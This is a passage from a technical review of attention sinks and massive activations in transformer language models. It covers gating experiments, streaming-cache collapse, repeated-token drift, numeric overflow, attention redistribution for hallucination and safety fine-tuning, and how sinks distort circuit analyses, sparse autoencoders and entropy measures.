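The gate on the values gives the clearest evidence that massive activations and attention sinks can be separated. It cut the largest activation by a factor of eight but left almost 30% of attention on the first token. A likely reason is that this gate depends on the sending token. It can shrink what a comma, for example, sends to all attending tokens, but it can't turn off a head's output at one particular attending token.

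Gating also helped on long texts. On RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning over long inputs, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens after its context window was extended beyond the training length, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then varied what the gate can depend on, in their seven-billion-parameter models.

| Gate depends on | One gate per | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
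|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current vector | Dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector | Head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current vector | Token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed) | Dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (fixed) | Head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (fixed) | Token | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

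Sinks nearly disappear when each head or each dimension has its own gate, computed from the current vector. With fixed gates, the sink rate stays above 40%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned form of gating that depends on the input, and the table supports this well. A single gate shared by all heads fails in both studies, which fits their conclusion because different heads need to be turned off at different tokens.

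They also list the token-embedding gate among the failures, which I think understates its effect. The gate depends only on the current token, not the context, yet it removes about a third of the sinks. Some heads, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, activate on particular tokens, and for those heads the token alone is enough to set the gate.

A gate can't do everything a sink does. It computes $g_i$ without information about how well earlier tokens match, while a sink's share of attention drops automatically when one matches strongly. A head that should contribute only when a match exists somewhere in the text could still use a sink, which may be why the rate falls to 4.5% rather than zero.

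*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes gated attention as already in production, citing Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Of those layers, 69 replace softmax attention with a form of linear attention that has a fixed-size memory, and the other 24 use gated softmax attention. A low average sink measurement for such a model could be misleading, because about three-quarters of its layers have no softmax weights to measure.

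### A pilot on newer designs

No one has published attention sink measurements at a million tokens for a model built to avoid sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) proposes such a test and sets its thresholds in advance. Kimi K3 would pass if the first token got less than 5% of attention at every context length and fail if it got more than 20% at any.

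A pilot trained four models of about one million parameters each for 1,500 steps on artificial sequences of 96 tokens, then tested them on sequences of up to 768. The models had to find a value planted in filler text. The first token received 31.6% of attention on average with plain softmax and 26.1% with a gate. But three training runs of the same softmax model gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so the difference is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. The gates had also barely learned to close, with an average value of 0.686, against 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model. The pilot reports the gate result as inconclusive.

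The two models that imitate Kimi K3's mix of layers failed at the task, finding the value less often than random guessing would. In these models, replacing the running sum of the residual stream with a learned weighting of earlier blocks' outputs cut the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the first token rose from 18.3% to 20.2%. Both activations are below 100, so neither would count as massive under the usual definition.

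Changing the loss gave the clearest result. The softmax model gave the first token 4.9% of attention when only the final answer counted in training, and 31.6% when every position counted. It found the planted value about equally often in both cases. The pilot's conclusion is that the objective creates the sink. But these percentages are averages over all attending positions, and in the answer-only model, nearly all of those positions make no prediction that counts in the loss. The loss experiments with long contexts have the same weakness.

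The pilot's figures also conflict with its claim that the gated model relies more heavily than the plain one on the end of a 768-token text. In its table, the gap between the last and first quarters is 0.2 points for the gated model and 15.2 for the plain one.

### Letting the first token read the prompt

The opposite approach is to keep the sink and use it to carry information. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes one row of the causal mask in one layer of trained models. While the model processes the prompt, BOS can attend to every prompt token at that layer. All other tokens, including those generated afterwards, keep the normal mask. Later tokens that attend to BOS can then receive a summary of the prompt instead of a constant.

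After the change, the BOS vector carried information about the prompt. From that vector alone, Zhu and colleagues could identify which of 500 prompts it came from, with peak accuracy of 68% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Attention to BOS also fell, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. This mirrors the experiments in which isolating a later token turned it into a sink.

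Average scores on four text benchmarks were 3.60 points higher than with the best alternative method in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.44 points higher in Gemma-3-12B. On four image-and-text benchmarks, accuracy gains ranged from 0.29 to 1.36 points, and many of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, which they excluded from the scores. One rival method, by contrast, ran with a single configuration and no tuning. On QuAC, a set of questions about a passage, Llama did better by answering directly (51.6 against 48.7).

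The 52 points matter more than the gains for judging whether a model needs a sink. Qwen3-VL lost much of its first-token sink without any retraining and still answered questions well, whereas clamping Llama-3-8B's massive activations removed its sink and ruined the model. Most of the attention in Qwen3-VL went to the question and instruction tokens, but Zhu and colleagues measured these as a group, so part of it may have gone to some other uninformative token. Perplexity can't settle the question either, because on ordinary text BOS would already have read the words that the model has to predict.

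### What disappearance shows about necessity

Sun, Canziani and colleagues' gated model matches the standard one in perplexity with a tenth of the sinks. So a seven-billion-parameter model doesn't need sinks to predict text well if it has another way to keep its heads' output small. Only gates that can respond to the input succeeded, and in the 15-billion-parameter model they were mostly shut. Heads still often contribute little, but the model no longer uses the first token to achieve this. These results don't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem, because it concerns heads whose output is a normalised average, and a gated head's output isn't one.

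Unmodified models also differ in how much they depend on massive activations. In a range of released models, Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. On WikiText, perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. They could not find a feature that reliably separates the fragile models from the robust ones. Falcon-2-11B's robustness may be partly an effect of the method. It builds up its large values in several steps, so later blocks can write them again after a single intervention.

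A model could also lose a rarely used skill with almost no change in perplexity. If its probability for the right word fell twentyfold on one token in every thousand, its perplexity would rise only from 10.10 to 10.13, and the table of gates would show 10.1 for both. Owen and colleagues' GPT-2 scored lower on HellaSwag after a change that had appeared harmless in the original experiment. The gated 15-billion-parameter model, however, nearly doubled its long-text score, which suggests that sinks have drawbacks too.

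## Which model behaviours does this machinery explain?

A model with gates can predict text well without sinks, but sinks may still cause some of the behaviour of models that have them. An account of sinks explains a behaviour if it predicts which outputs will change, on which inputs, when someone makes a specified change to the model. Finding sinks in a model that misbehaves doesn't explain the misbehaviour, because nearly all models have sinks.

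### When the first tokens leave memory

While a language model writes, it stores the key and value of every earlier token to avoid computing them again. This store grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that this works until the text outgrows the store and the first token is dropped, when perplexity jumps. On a book of 65,000 tokens, LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the store held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020.

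The softmax formula predicts a failure of this kind. If token 1 disappears from the store, every other token's share of attention becomes

$$A'_{i,j} = \frac{A_{i,j}}{1-A_{i,1}}$$

If a head gave the first token 90% of its attention and that token is removed, every other token's share grows tenfold. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-strength average of irrelevant tokens, and this happens in most heads at once.

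If the first tokens matter only as a sink, their content should be irrelevant. Xiao and colleagues replaced the four initial tokens with line breaks and got a perplexity of 5.60, almost as good as with the original words. Another method discards the key-value cache and reprocesses the latest tokens from scratch at every step. It also works well, though it is up to 22 times slower. On the sink account, it works because reprocessing makes the oldest token in the window a true first token, and so a sink, whereas the cached tokens had all attended to earlier text.

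The account is worse at predicting how severe the failure will be. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books for different numbers of initial tokens kept, with cache size held constant for each model.

| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

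Falcon and Pythia get clearly worse without their first tokens, but they don't collapse. Training explains part of the variation. Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. Without any initial tokens, the ordinary model's perplexity was 27.87 and the other's was 1,235, so a model trained with the same token always in first position does worse when that token is missing. But this doesn't explain why LLaMA2 collapses, since it usually had a random token in first position during training.

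A third small model used a softmax with 1 added to the denominator, which gives every head a null position. Its perplexity was 29,214 with no initial tokens and 19.90 with one, so it had evidently still learned to rely on the first token.

The failure also affects a chatbot's answers. Xiao and colleagues joined exam questions from ARC-Easy into one long stream and gave it to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model. The model answered 0.12% correctly when it kept only recent tokens and 91.37% when it also kept the first four. It scored 91.29% when it received each question separately. Streaming collapse therefore passes the test, although engineers cause it by deleting part of the model's memory. The next case occurs in an unmodified model.

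### Repeating one word

When a user asks some models to repeat a single word many times, they comply for a while and then drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the drift to the circuit that marks the first token.

In LLaMA2-7B, many heads in the first attention layer give little weight to a token that matches the one attending, so they mostly look at other tokens. The first token has no others to look at, which is why its attention output stays unmixed. A long run of identical tokens can produce nearly the same output. Suppose $k$ ordinary tokens come before $n$ copies of a word, and each ordinary token's logit is higher than a copy's by $g$. The ordinary tokens then receive a share of

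$$\frac{k\,e^{g}}{k\,e^{g}+n}$$

With $k=5$ and $g=3$, the share of attention that doesn't go to the copies is 50% after 100 copies, 9% after 1,000 and 2% after 4,000. The copies together act like a single copy. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies $n$ grows, the last copy's representation approaches the one it would have if it were the only token in the text.

In Kiya and colleagues' repeated-token texts, nothing came before the run, so $k$ was zero and 64 copies were enough.

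After the first layer, the repeated tokens triggered the same amplifier as a real first token. Yona and colleagues identified units 7890 and 10411 in LLaMA2-7B's second feed-forward block, the same two that Mao and colleagues found. Setting them to zero shrank the vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the repeated tokens no longer had the large norms associated with heavy attention in later layers.

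Yona and colleagues base their repair on this mechanism. For unit 7890, they copy the value of one of its two projections at the second token, which is normally not a sink, to every later token. The first token keeps its own value, so the model keeps its ordinary sink but can't form new ones through that unit. In sample outputs, the patched model keeps repeating the word where the original had drifted.

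The patch had little effect on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA2-7B's scores changed by −0.18 to +0.97 points. Mistral-7B's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points. These drops are small, but their consistency suggests that the patch does reduce performance.

Drift after long runs of one token is the behaviour that the sink machinery explains best. We can tell from the explanation which inputs cause the drift, which components to edit, and which outputs the edit should change (the continuations of those runs). But some words, such as "dust", never set off the circuit in LLaMA2-7B, however often they are repeated, and nobody has explained why. Four models needed between 450 and 4,000 repetitions, and Yona and colleagues report that the details of the first attention layer are specific to LLaMA2. They show the repair only on individual outputs, so its success rate is unknown. The sink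 mechanism also doesn't explain why the drift can make a model reproduce text from its training data.

### Numbers that don't fit

Massive activations can also cause overflow when a model runs in float16, a 16-bit format that turns numbers above 65,504 into infinity. Engineers have reported such overflows in Google's Gemma 3 models.

One overflow on the first token invalidates every later prediction. Normalisation divides infinity by infinity, which gives an invalid number. That number enters the token's key, then its logit, and then the softmax denominator of every token that attends to it. Much smaller activations can also cause an overflow, because RMSNorm squares each value before summing, and the square of 256 already exceeds the limit. Software therefore usually computes RMSNorm in 32 bits.

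Under this mechanism, scaling down the whole residual stream would fix an overflow. If the embeddings and every block's output were ten times smaller, each block would still receive the same normalised input, and the model's predictions would stay the same apart from rounding.

This machinery also predicts which errors are harmless, such as rounding in bfloat16. That format has a very large range but keeps only about two decimal digits. Near 2,500, the numbers it can represent are 16 apart, so rounding changes a massive activation by at most 8, or 0.3%. The activation normally varies far more than that between texts, and the model doesn't depend on this variation.

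In eight-bit storage, a massive activation can reduce the precision of every value that shares its scale, as outlier features also do. Giving each token its own scale should protect tokens without massive activations from this loss.

These predictions are specific and largely correct, but they concern how a computer stores a model's numbers. They don't help explain why the model gives one answer rather than another.

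### Taking attention away from sinks

If sinks absorb attention that a model could use, moving some of it elsewhere might improve the model's answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on sinks that appear later in a text in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*. They counted a token as a sink if the average attention it received was more than five times the average for all tokens. Across 18 datasets, the BOS marker made up 48% of the sinks, full stops 29% and line breaks 19%.

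Their method multiplies the attention on later sinks by a factor $\beta$ below one and divides what it frees among the other tokens, in proportion to their existing shares. If the later sinks hold a share $S$ and the non-sink tokens a share $r$, every non-sink token's share grows by the factor

$$1+\frac{(1-\beta)S}{r}$$

With $S=0.2$, $r=0.3$ and $\beta=0.4$, the factor is 1.4. The relative weights of the non-sink tokens don't change, so the method mainly increases the size of the head's output.

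Yu and colleagues applied this to one head at a time in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy rose in more than 76.8% of cases and fell by 0.39% in the worst case. Random noise would have raised it only about half the time. The result is causal evidence that the model's balance between sinks and other tokens isn't ideal for exam questions.

However, the account doesn't predict which heads to change. Yu and colleagues find them by testing each head on a small set of held-out questions. Changing the chosen heads raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 61.89% to 69.19% in Llama-30B and from 65.79% to 68.40% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model. About two-thirds of the LLaMA2 gain comes from a single test, COPA, where accuracy rose from 77% to 89%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other six tests. With five worked examples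 per question, the LLaMA2 model's average gain was only 0.30 points. To explain these errors, the account would have to predict which questions the model gets wrong because of a sink.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim et al., 2025) studies sinks in models that answer questions about images. These models convert an image into visual tokens, which a language model processes along with the text. Some visual tokens, mostly in the background, attract attention whatever word the model is processing. They have massive activations in the same dimensions as the text sinks (1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, as in LLaMA2). Kang and colleagues classify a token as a sink if its value in one of these dimensions is at least 20 times the root-mean-square of its vector. At width 4,096, a token at this threshold has about a tenth of its squared length in that dimension, so the criterion is much looser than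 the one for massive activations.

Blocking text tokens from attending to the visual sinks barely changed performance, but blocking the same number of random visual tokens caused a large drop. The visual sinks evidently carry little image information that the model needs.

Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on image and text sinks to the visual tokens that aren't sinks. They did this only in heads that already attend mainly to informative parts of the image. The table gives two measures of hallucination, meaning claims about things that aren't in the picture. The first is the rate of invented objects in captions, where lower is better. The second is accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

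| Model | Invented objects (CHAIR) | Accuracy (POPE) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 43.2 | 84.8 → 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 → 17.3 | 85.5 → 86.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 88.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 → 31.8 | 87.8 → 88.6 |

Hallucinations decrease in all four models, but most remain, so sinks may contribute to them without being the main cause. The improvement might also come from the extra attention on the image, regardless of where that attention was taken from. Kang and colleagues compared different destinations for the attention but always took it from sinks, so we can't tell from their experiment whether taking it from sinks matters.

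Moving attention in all heads instead of only the selected ones left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce answers, so it scored 0.0 on three benchmarks. The off-switch account predicts serious damage in this case, because moving attention away from sinks in every head forces dormant heads to write to the residual stream. Blocking only the visual sinks was harmless, probably because BOS was still available as a sink.

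Su and colleagues say that visual sinks divert focus from the important objects, and they group Kang and colleagues' method with others that redirect attention to reduce hallucination. *SAGE* (2026) claims that hallucinations often appear within five tokens after the model generates a sink token. The strength of this correlation depends on how common sink tokens are. If one token in ten is a sink and they are evenly spaced, half of all tokens fall within five steps of the last sink by chance. Sinks are also often full stops, after which a caption usually moves on to a new object, which it may invent. One could test whether the sink itself contributes by weakening it while leaving the full stop in place and checking whether the next sentence becomes more accurate.

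### Sinks and harmful fine-tuning

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, connect sinks to a safety problem. Companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a small amount of harmful material in that data can weaken the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. For each head, Liu and colleagues measure the average attention to the most attended token, first on harmful requests with harmful answers and then on harmful requests with refusals. They call the difference the sink divergence:

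$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

They report that sink divergence separates the heads into a positive and a negative group. Any measurement that takes both signs would do the same, so the split alone doesn't show that there are two kinds of head. As further evidence, they report that the positive group grows as the share of harmful training data rises. Under one existing defence, it grew from 553 to 580 heads when the share went from zero to half. The 27 added heads are under 3% of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B, the study's main model.

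Zeroing heads gives more direct evidence, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. According to a heading, a figure caption and a later summary, zeroing positive heads makes the model less harmful, while one sentence in the text states the opposite.

The off-switch account would support that one sentence. A head with positive divergence attends more to the sink on harmful answers than on refusals, so it is less active on harmful answers. Zeroing it should then damage refusals more than harmful answers.

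Liu and colleagues' defence adds a penalty for positive divergence to the training loss. With 10% harmful data, the penalty reduced the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 27.6% to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best of six competing methods. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 64.7% to 68.5%.

It is much weaker as evidence that sinks have a role in learning harmful behaviour. Computing the penalty requires examples of harmful answers and refusals at every training step, and with those examples, a penalty on any statistic that differs between the two might also help. Unsafe answers also fell from 15.1% to 5.5% when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, so the penalty does more than stop the model from learning harmful behaviour from that data. Length could also matter, because average attention to a sink depends on the length of the text, and refusals may be shorter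 than harmful answers. A useful control would apply the same kind of penalty to some other property of the heads, using the same examples.

### Can a constant explain a difference?

Streaming collapse and repeated words are both failures, and in both the sink is missing or in the wrong place. On ordinary text, the sink is where it should be, and there is a general argument that it can't explain much. Write the model's output on text $x$ as $f(x, m(x))$, where $m(x)$ stands for the massive activations. If replacing them with their average $\bar m$ changes nothing, then for any two texts

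$$f(x,m(x)) - f(x',m(x')) \approx f(x,\bar m) - f(x',\bar m)$$

The right-hand side contains no massive activation that depends on the text, so something else must make the model answer differently on $x$ and $x'$. The model may need the constant, as the zeroing experiments suggest, but it needs it equally for both texts.

The argument is sound, and its premise held for average scores on ordinary text, but it doesn't cover inputs where different tokens carry the massive activations. When one word is repeated many times, the values may be quite normal, but they appear on hundreds of tokens that shouldn't have them. Averages calculated for the first token and the first full stop don't measure this.

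Whether the BOS vector stays constant also depends on how the model processes the text. When Zhu and colleagues let BOS attend to the prompt, its vector was no longer constant. They also fine-tuned three models on two tests, with and without this change, and the change improved scores in all six comparisons, by 0.69 to 3.07 points. They used one random seed for each, so the smaller gains may be noise. The results suggest that later tokens can use information placed on BOS.

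The main reply to the argument is that averaging the massive activations leaves a head's choice between the sink and other tokens free to vary. With $s$ for the sink's logit and $Z$ for the sum of $e^{s_{i,j}}$ over all other tokens, the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink is

$$a = \frac{Z}{Z+e^{s}}$$

Even if $s$ is the same on every text, $a$ changes with $Z$. In the earlier example with 99 tokens, $a$ rises from 0.10 to 0.88 when one of them matches. Without the sink, $a$ would always be 1. The sink therefore makes the strength of the head's output depend on the text. Replacing the massive activations with their averages can't reveal this dependence, because the heads still switch on and off as usual.

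The formula also limits what the reply can establish. While $s$ is constant, all the variation in $a$ comes from the other tokens, and the sink only sets the level that a match has to exceed. Context can change $s$ as well, for example through the deactivation neurons in GPT-2, but in that case the neuron controls the head through the sink.

How much this accounts for depends on which two texts we compare. Let $u$ be the attention-weighted average value of the non-sink tokens minus the sink's value, so that the head's output is a constant plus $a\,u$. The difference between its outputs on two texts is then exactly

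$$a_1u_1 - a_2u_2 = (a_1-a_2)\,\frac{u_1+u_2}{2} + \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\,(u_1-u_2)$$

The first term comes from the switch and the second from the content that the head moves.

Suppose a head copies information about countries, and the two prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The head finds a match in both, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ are about equal and the first term nearly vanishes. Almost all of the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" therefore comes from the second term, which depends on what the head reads from "France" or "Italy". The sink explains why the head contributes little when a sentence has no country in it, but it barely affects the choice between the two capitals.

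The switch matters more when the texts differ in kind. For the LLaMA2-7B head that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text, the first term may be much of the difference in output. If the off-switch account is right, removing only the sink from this head's attention should mainly damage predictions on Wikipedia text, where the head would start writing an average of irrelevant tokens. This would be the opposite of the effect of Guo and colleagues' zeroing, and the prediction would be easy to test.

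Fixing $a$ at its average value in every head would test the reply more broadly. Attention could still vary among the ordinary tokens, but the heads could no longer switch on and off, so any outputs that changed would be those that depend on switching. Yu and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues, raised $a$ in selected heads. Their results show that the level of $a$ matters, but they don't show how much of the model's behaviour depends on its variation from text to text.

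## When do sinks and massive activations distort a circuit analysis?

A sink can mislead researchers even when it plays no part in the behaviour they are studying, because it fills most of an attention map. A massive activation similarly dominates any statistic that sums squared values. The size of the distortion depends on the method, and most methods have an easy correction.

### Reading attention maps

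Attention maps leave out the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring what each token contributes to the head's output. For attending token $i$ and attended token $j$, they compute the length

$$\lVert A_{i,j}\,f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x) = W_O^\top\,(W_V^\top x + b_V)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $b_V$ is a bias that some models add to the value.

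Suppose a head gives BOS 90% of its attention and a name 8%, and $f$ has length 0.1 for BOS and 1 for the name. Their contributions then have lengths 0.09 and 0.08. On the attention map, BOS looks roughly eleven times as important as the name, but the two contribute about equally.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Separators, full stops and commas had large attention weights, as Clark and colleagues had found, but generally contributed little. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). This supports the suggestion that BERT's heads attend to separators as a no-op. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

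The correction works best when the sink's value vector is close to zero. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks add nearly the same vector to every token, and if that vector is long, the corrected map still shows a large contribution that is identical on every text. Since the shares sum to one, the sink's value $v_s$ can come out of the sum:

$$o_i = v_s + \sum_{j\neq s} A_{i,j}\,(v_j - v_s)$$

The length of $A_{i,j}(v_j - v_s)$, where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector, measures how far token $j$ moves the head's output from $v_s$, its output when it attends only to the sink. The sink's own entry in the map is therefore zero.

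Researchers don't always want an attention map with the sink removed. A head may have failed to copy a name because the sink received a higher attention score than the name, and a map without the sink doesn't show this. It makes sense to keep maps both with and without the sink.

### Ablation and the first token

Zero-ablation can destroy a constant that the model needs, so it is safer to substitute the value from another prompt or an average across prompts at the same position. Averaging over all positions can badly distort the activations. For example, if one dimension of a 100-token text holds 2,500 at the first token and 0.2 at every other, its average over all positions is 25.2. Mean-ablation with this average damages every position, because it leaves the first token with 1% of its massive activation and gives the other tokens about 126 times their usual value.

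Including or omitting the BOS token also changes the results. Without it, the first word of the prompt becomes the sink in most LLaMA-type models. In a prompt that starts "Mary and John went to the shop", most heads would appear to attend to Mary, and a researcher looking for heads that track names would find far too many. Models that depend on BOS, such as Mistral-7B, nearly lose the sink instead. A researcher can avoid most of these problems by following the model's training convention for BOS and keeping words that matter to the task out of first position.

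Punctuation needs the same care, because in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break also carries massive activations. Moving the first full stop in a prompt therefore also moves a sink.

### Sparse autoencoders and the first position

Many recent circuit studies trace features instead of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. They usually judge an SAE by how much of the variance in the activations it reproduces, and rank its features by how much the model's predictions worsen when each one is removed.

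*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper on SAEs trained by OpenAI, reports that activation vectors at the first position are generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions and unusually easy to reconstruct. Yet at the layers where these vectors are long, replacing them with their reconstructions hurt the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. This makes sense if heads in later layers attend to the first token by default, because a small error in its vector would then affect every later token.

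Developers have dealt with the problem in different ways. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalise each token's vector before encoding it. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, were trained only on tokens other than BOS, end markers and padding. Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Qwen models, removed activations with extreme norms during training.

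Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what happens without such precautions. They trained SAEs several times, from different random starting points, on the middle layers of ten models. In these layers, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), which they attribute to massive activations. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into

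$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained and "content" means everything outside PC1. An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is near zero and the total understates the content error by a factor of $1/(1-w_1)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is about 890. The SAE there explained 99.96% of the variance and still missed 33% of the content.

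The ranking of features fared worse. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if another training run produced a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important features that recurred, for two kinds of SAE. TopK SAEs limit only the number of features active at once, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty penalise the total size of the activations.

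| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

In the worst-affected models, most of the features that seemed most important were artifacts of a single training run, and they recurred in other runs less often than features picked at random.

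This happens because a TopK SAE can reconstruct the same direction in many ways. If a vector has length 2,900 along PC1, one feature along PC1 can reproduce it with an activation of 2,900. Two features that point 45° to either side of PC1 can also reproduce it, each with an activation of about 2,051, because their sideways components cancel. TopK doesn't favour either solution, but a penalty on total activation favours the single feature, because its total is 2,900 and the pair's is about 4,102.

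Removing one of the two leaning features leaves a sideways error of 1,450, about 70 times the length of an ordinary vector if that length is about 20. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of a top feature outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. Such a feature seems important because it offsets another feature's error, so the damage from removing it is weak evidence about what the model computes.

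Two corrections make the top-ranked features recur more often. The first subtracts PC1 before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. In affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The second works on an existing SAE and drops from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7–3.9% of the features, and the remaining top 50 recurred 77.5–96% of the time. Neither correction makes SAEs stable overall, since recurrence for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

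Excluding the first position, as Gemma Scope does with BOS, is a simpler fix, but it doesn't work for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, presumably because other tokens also carry massive activations. Among public SAEs, the content error was typically 1.02–1.05 times the reported error for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 times for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 times for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope ratio falls to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8% of activations with extreme length, as its developers did in training, so the discrepancy mainly affects people who apply those SAEs to every token.

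Attribution graphs show the linear effect of one feature on another for a given prompt. To make those effects linear, researchers hold the attention pattern and the normalisation fixed at their values from that run. An edge therefore measures how strongly one feature affects another under that attention pattern and normalisation. It can't show that a head gave a token little attention because BOS had a higher score, so the graph omits a sink's main effect, which is to switch heads on and off. To recover that effect, researchers have to trace separately which features shaped the relevant queries and keys.

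### Entropy and the compression valley

Statistics that summarise a whole text in one number are the easiest to distort. If one of 100 tokens has a vector of length 2,900 and the other 99 have length 20, the long one holds

$$\frac{2900^2}{2900^2 + 99\times 20^2} \approx 99.5\%$$

of the total squared length. Averaging the 100 vectors to represent the text gives much the same result. If the ordinary vectors point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 2, while the long vector alone contributes 29. Two texts with nothing in common would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

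This bears on a pattern called the compression valley. Researchers treat the vectors of all tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

and $e^{H}$ can be read as the effective number of directions that the tokens occupy. In many models the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end.

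Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the valley to massive activations. Write $M$ for the squared length of the BOS vector, $R$ for the summed squared lengths of all the other vectors, and $\alpha$ for how closely those others line up with BOS, from 0 to 1. They prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof bounds the largest squared singular value of $X$ from below by the squared norm of $X$'s projection onto the BOS direction. When $M$ is far larger than $R$, the first singular value accounts for almost all of the squared norm of $X$, so the entropy must be close to zero whatever the other tokens do.

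The 100-token example shows how little we can then learn from the measure. The table gives the effective number of directions for two opposite cases. In both, the ordinary tokens are perpendicular to BOS.

| The 99 ordinary tokens | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Each in its own direction | 1.05 | 99 |
| All in the same direction | 1.03 | 1 |

With BOS included, a text whose words are all distinct and a text whose words have all collapsed into one look practically the same.

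Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a real phase of computation. They argue that the early layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers compress it and stop mixing, and the last layers refine it into a prediction. In six models given 7,500 school maths problems, entropy fell and sinks appeared at the layers where the BOS vector grew. They also report that classifiers trained on a layer's vectors worked best at 25–75% of the model's depth. On 32 text-embedding tasks, those layers did 10–20% better than early and late ones. Next-word prediction, however, kept improving through the last layer.

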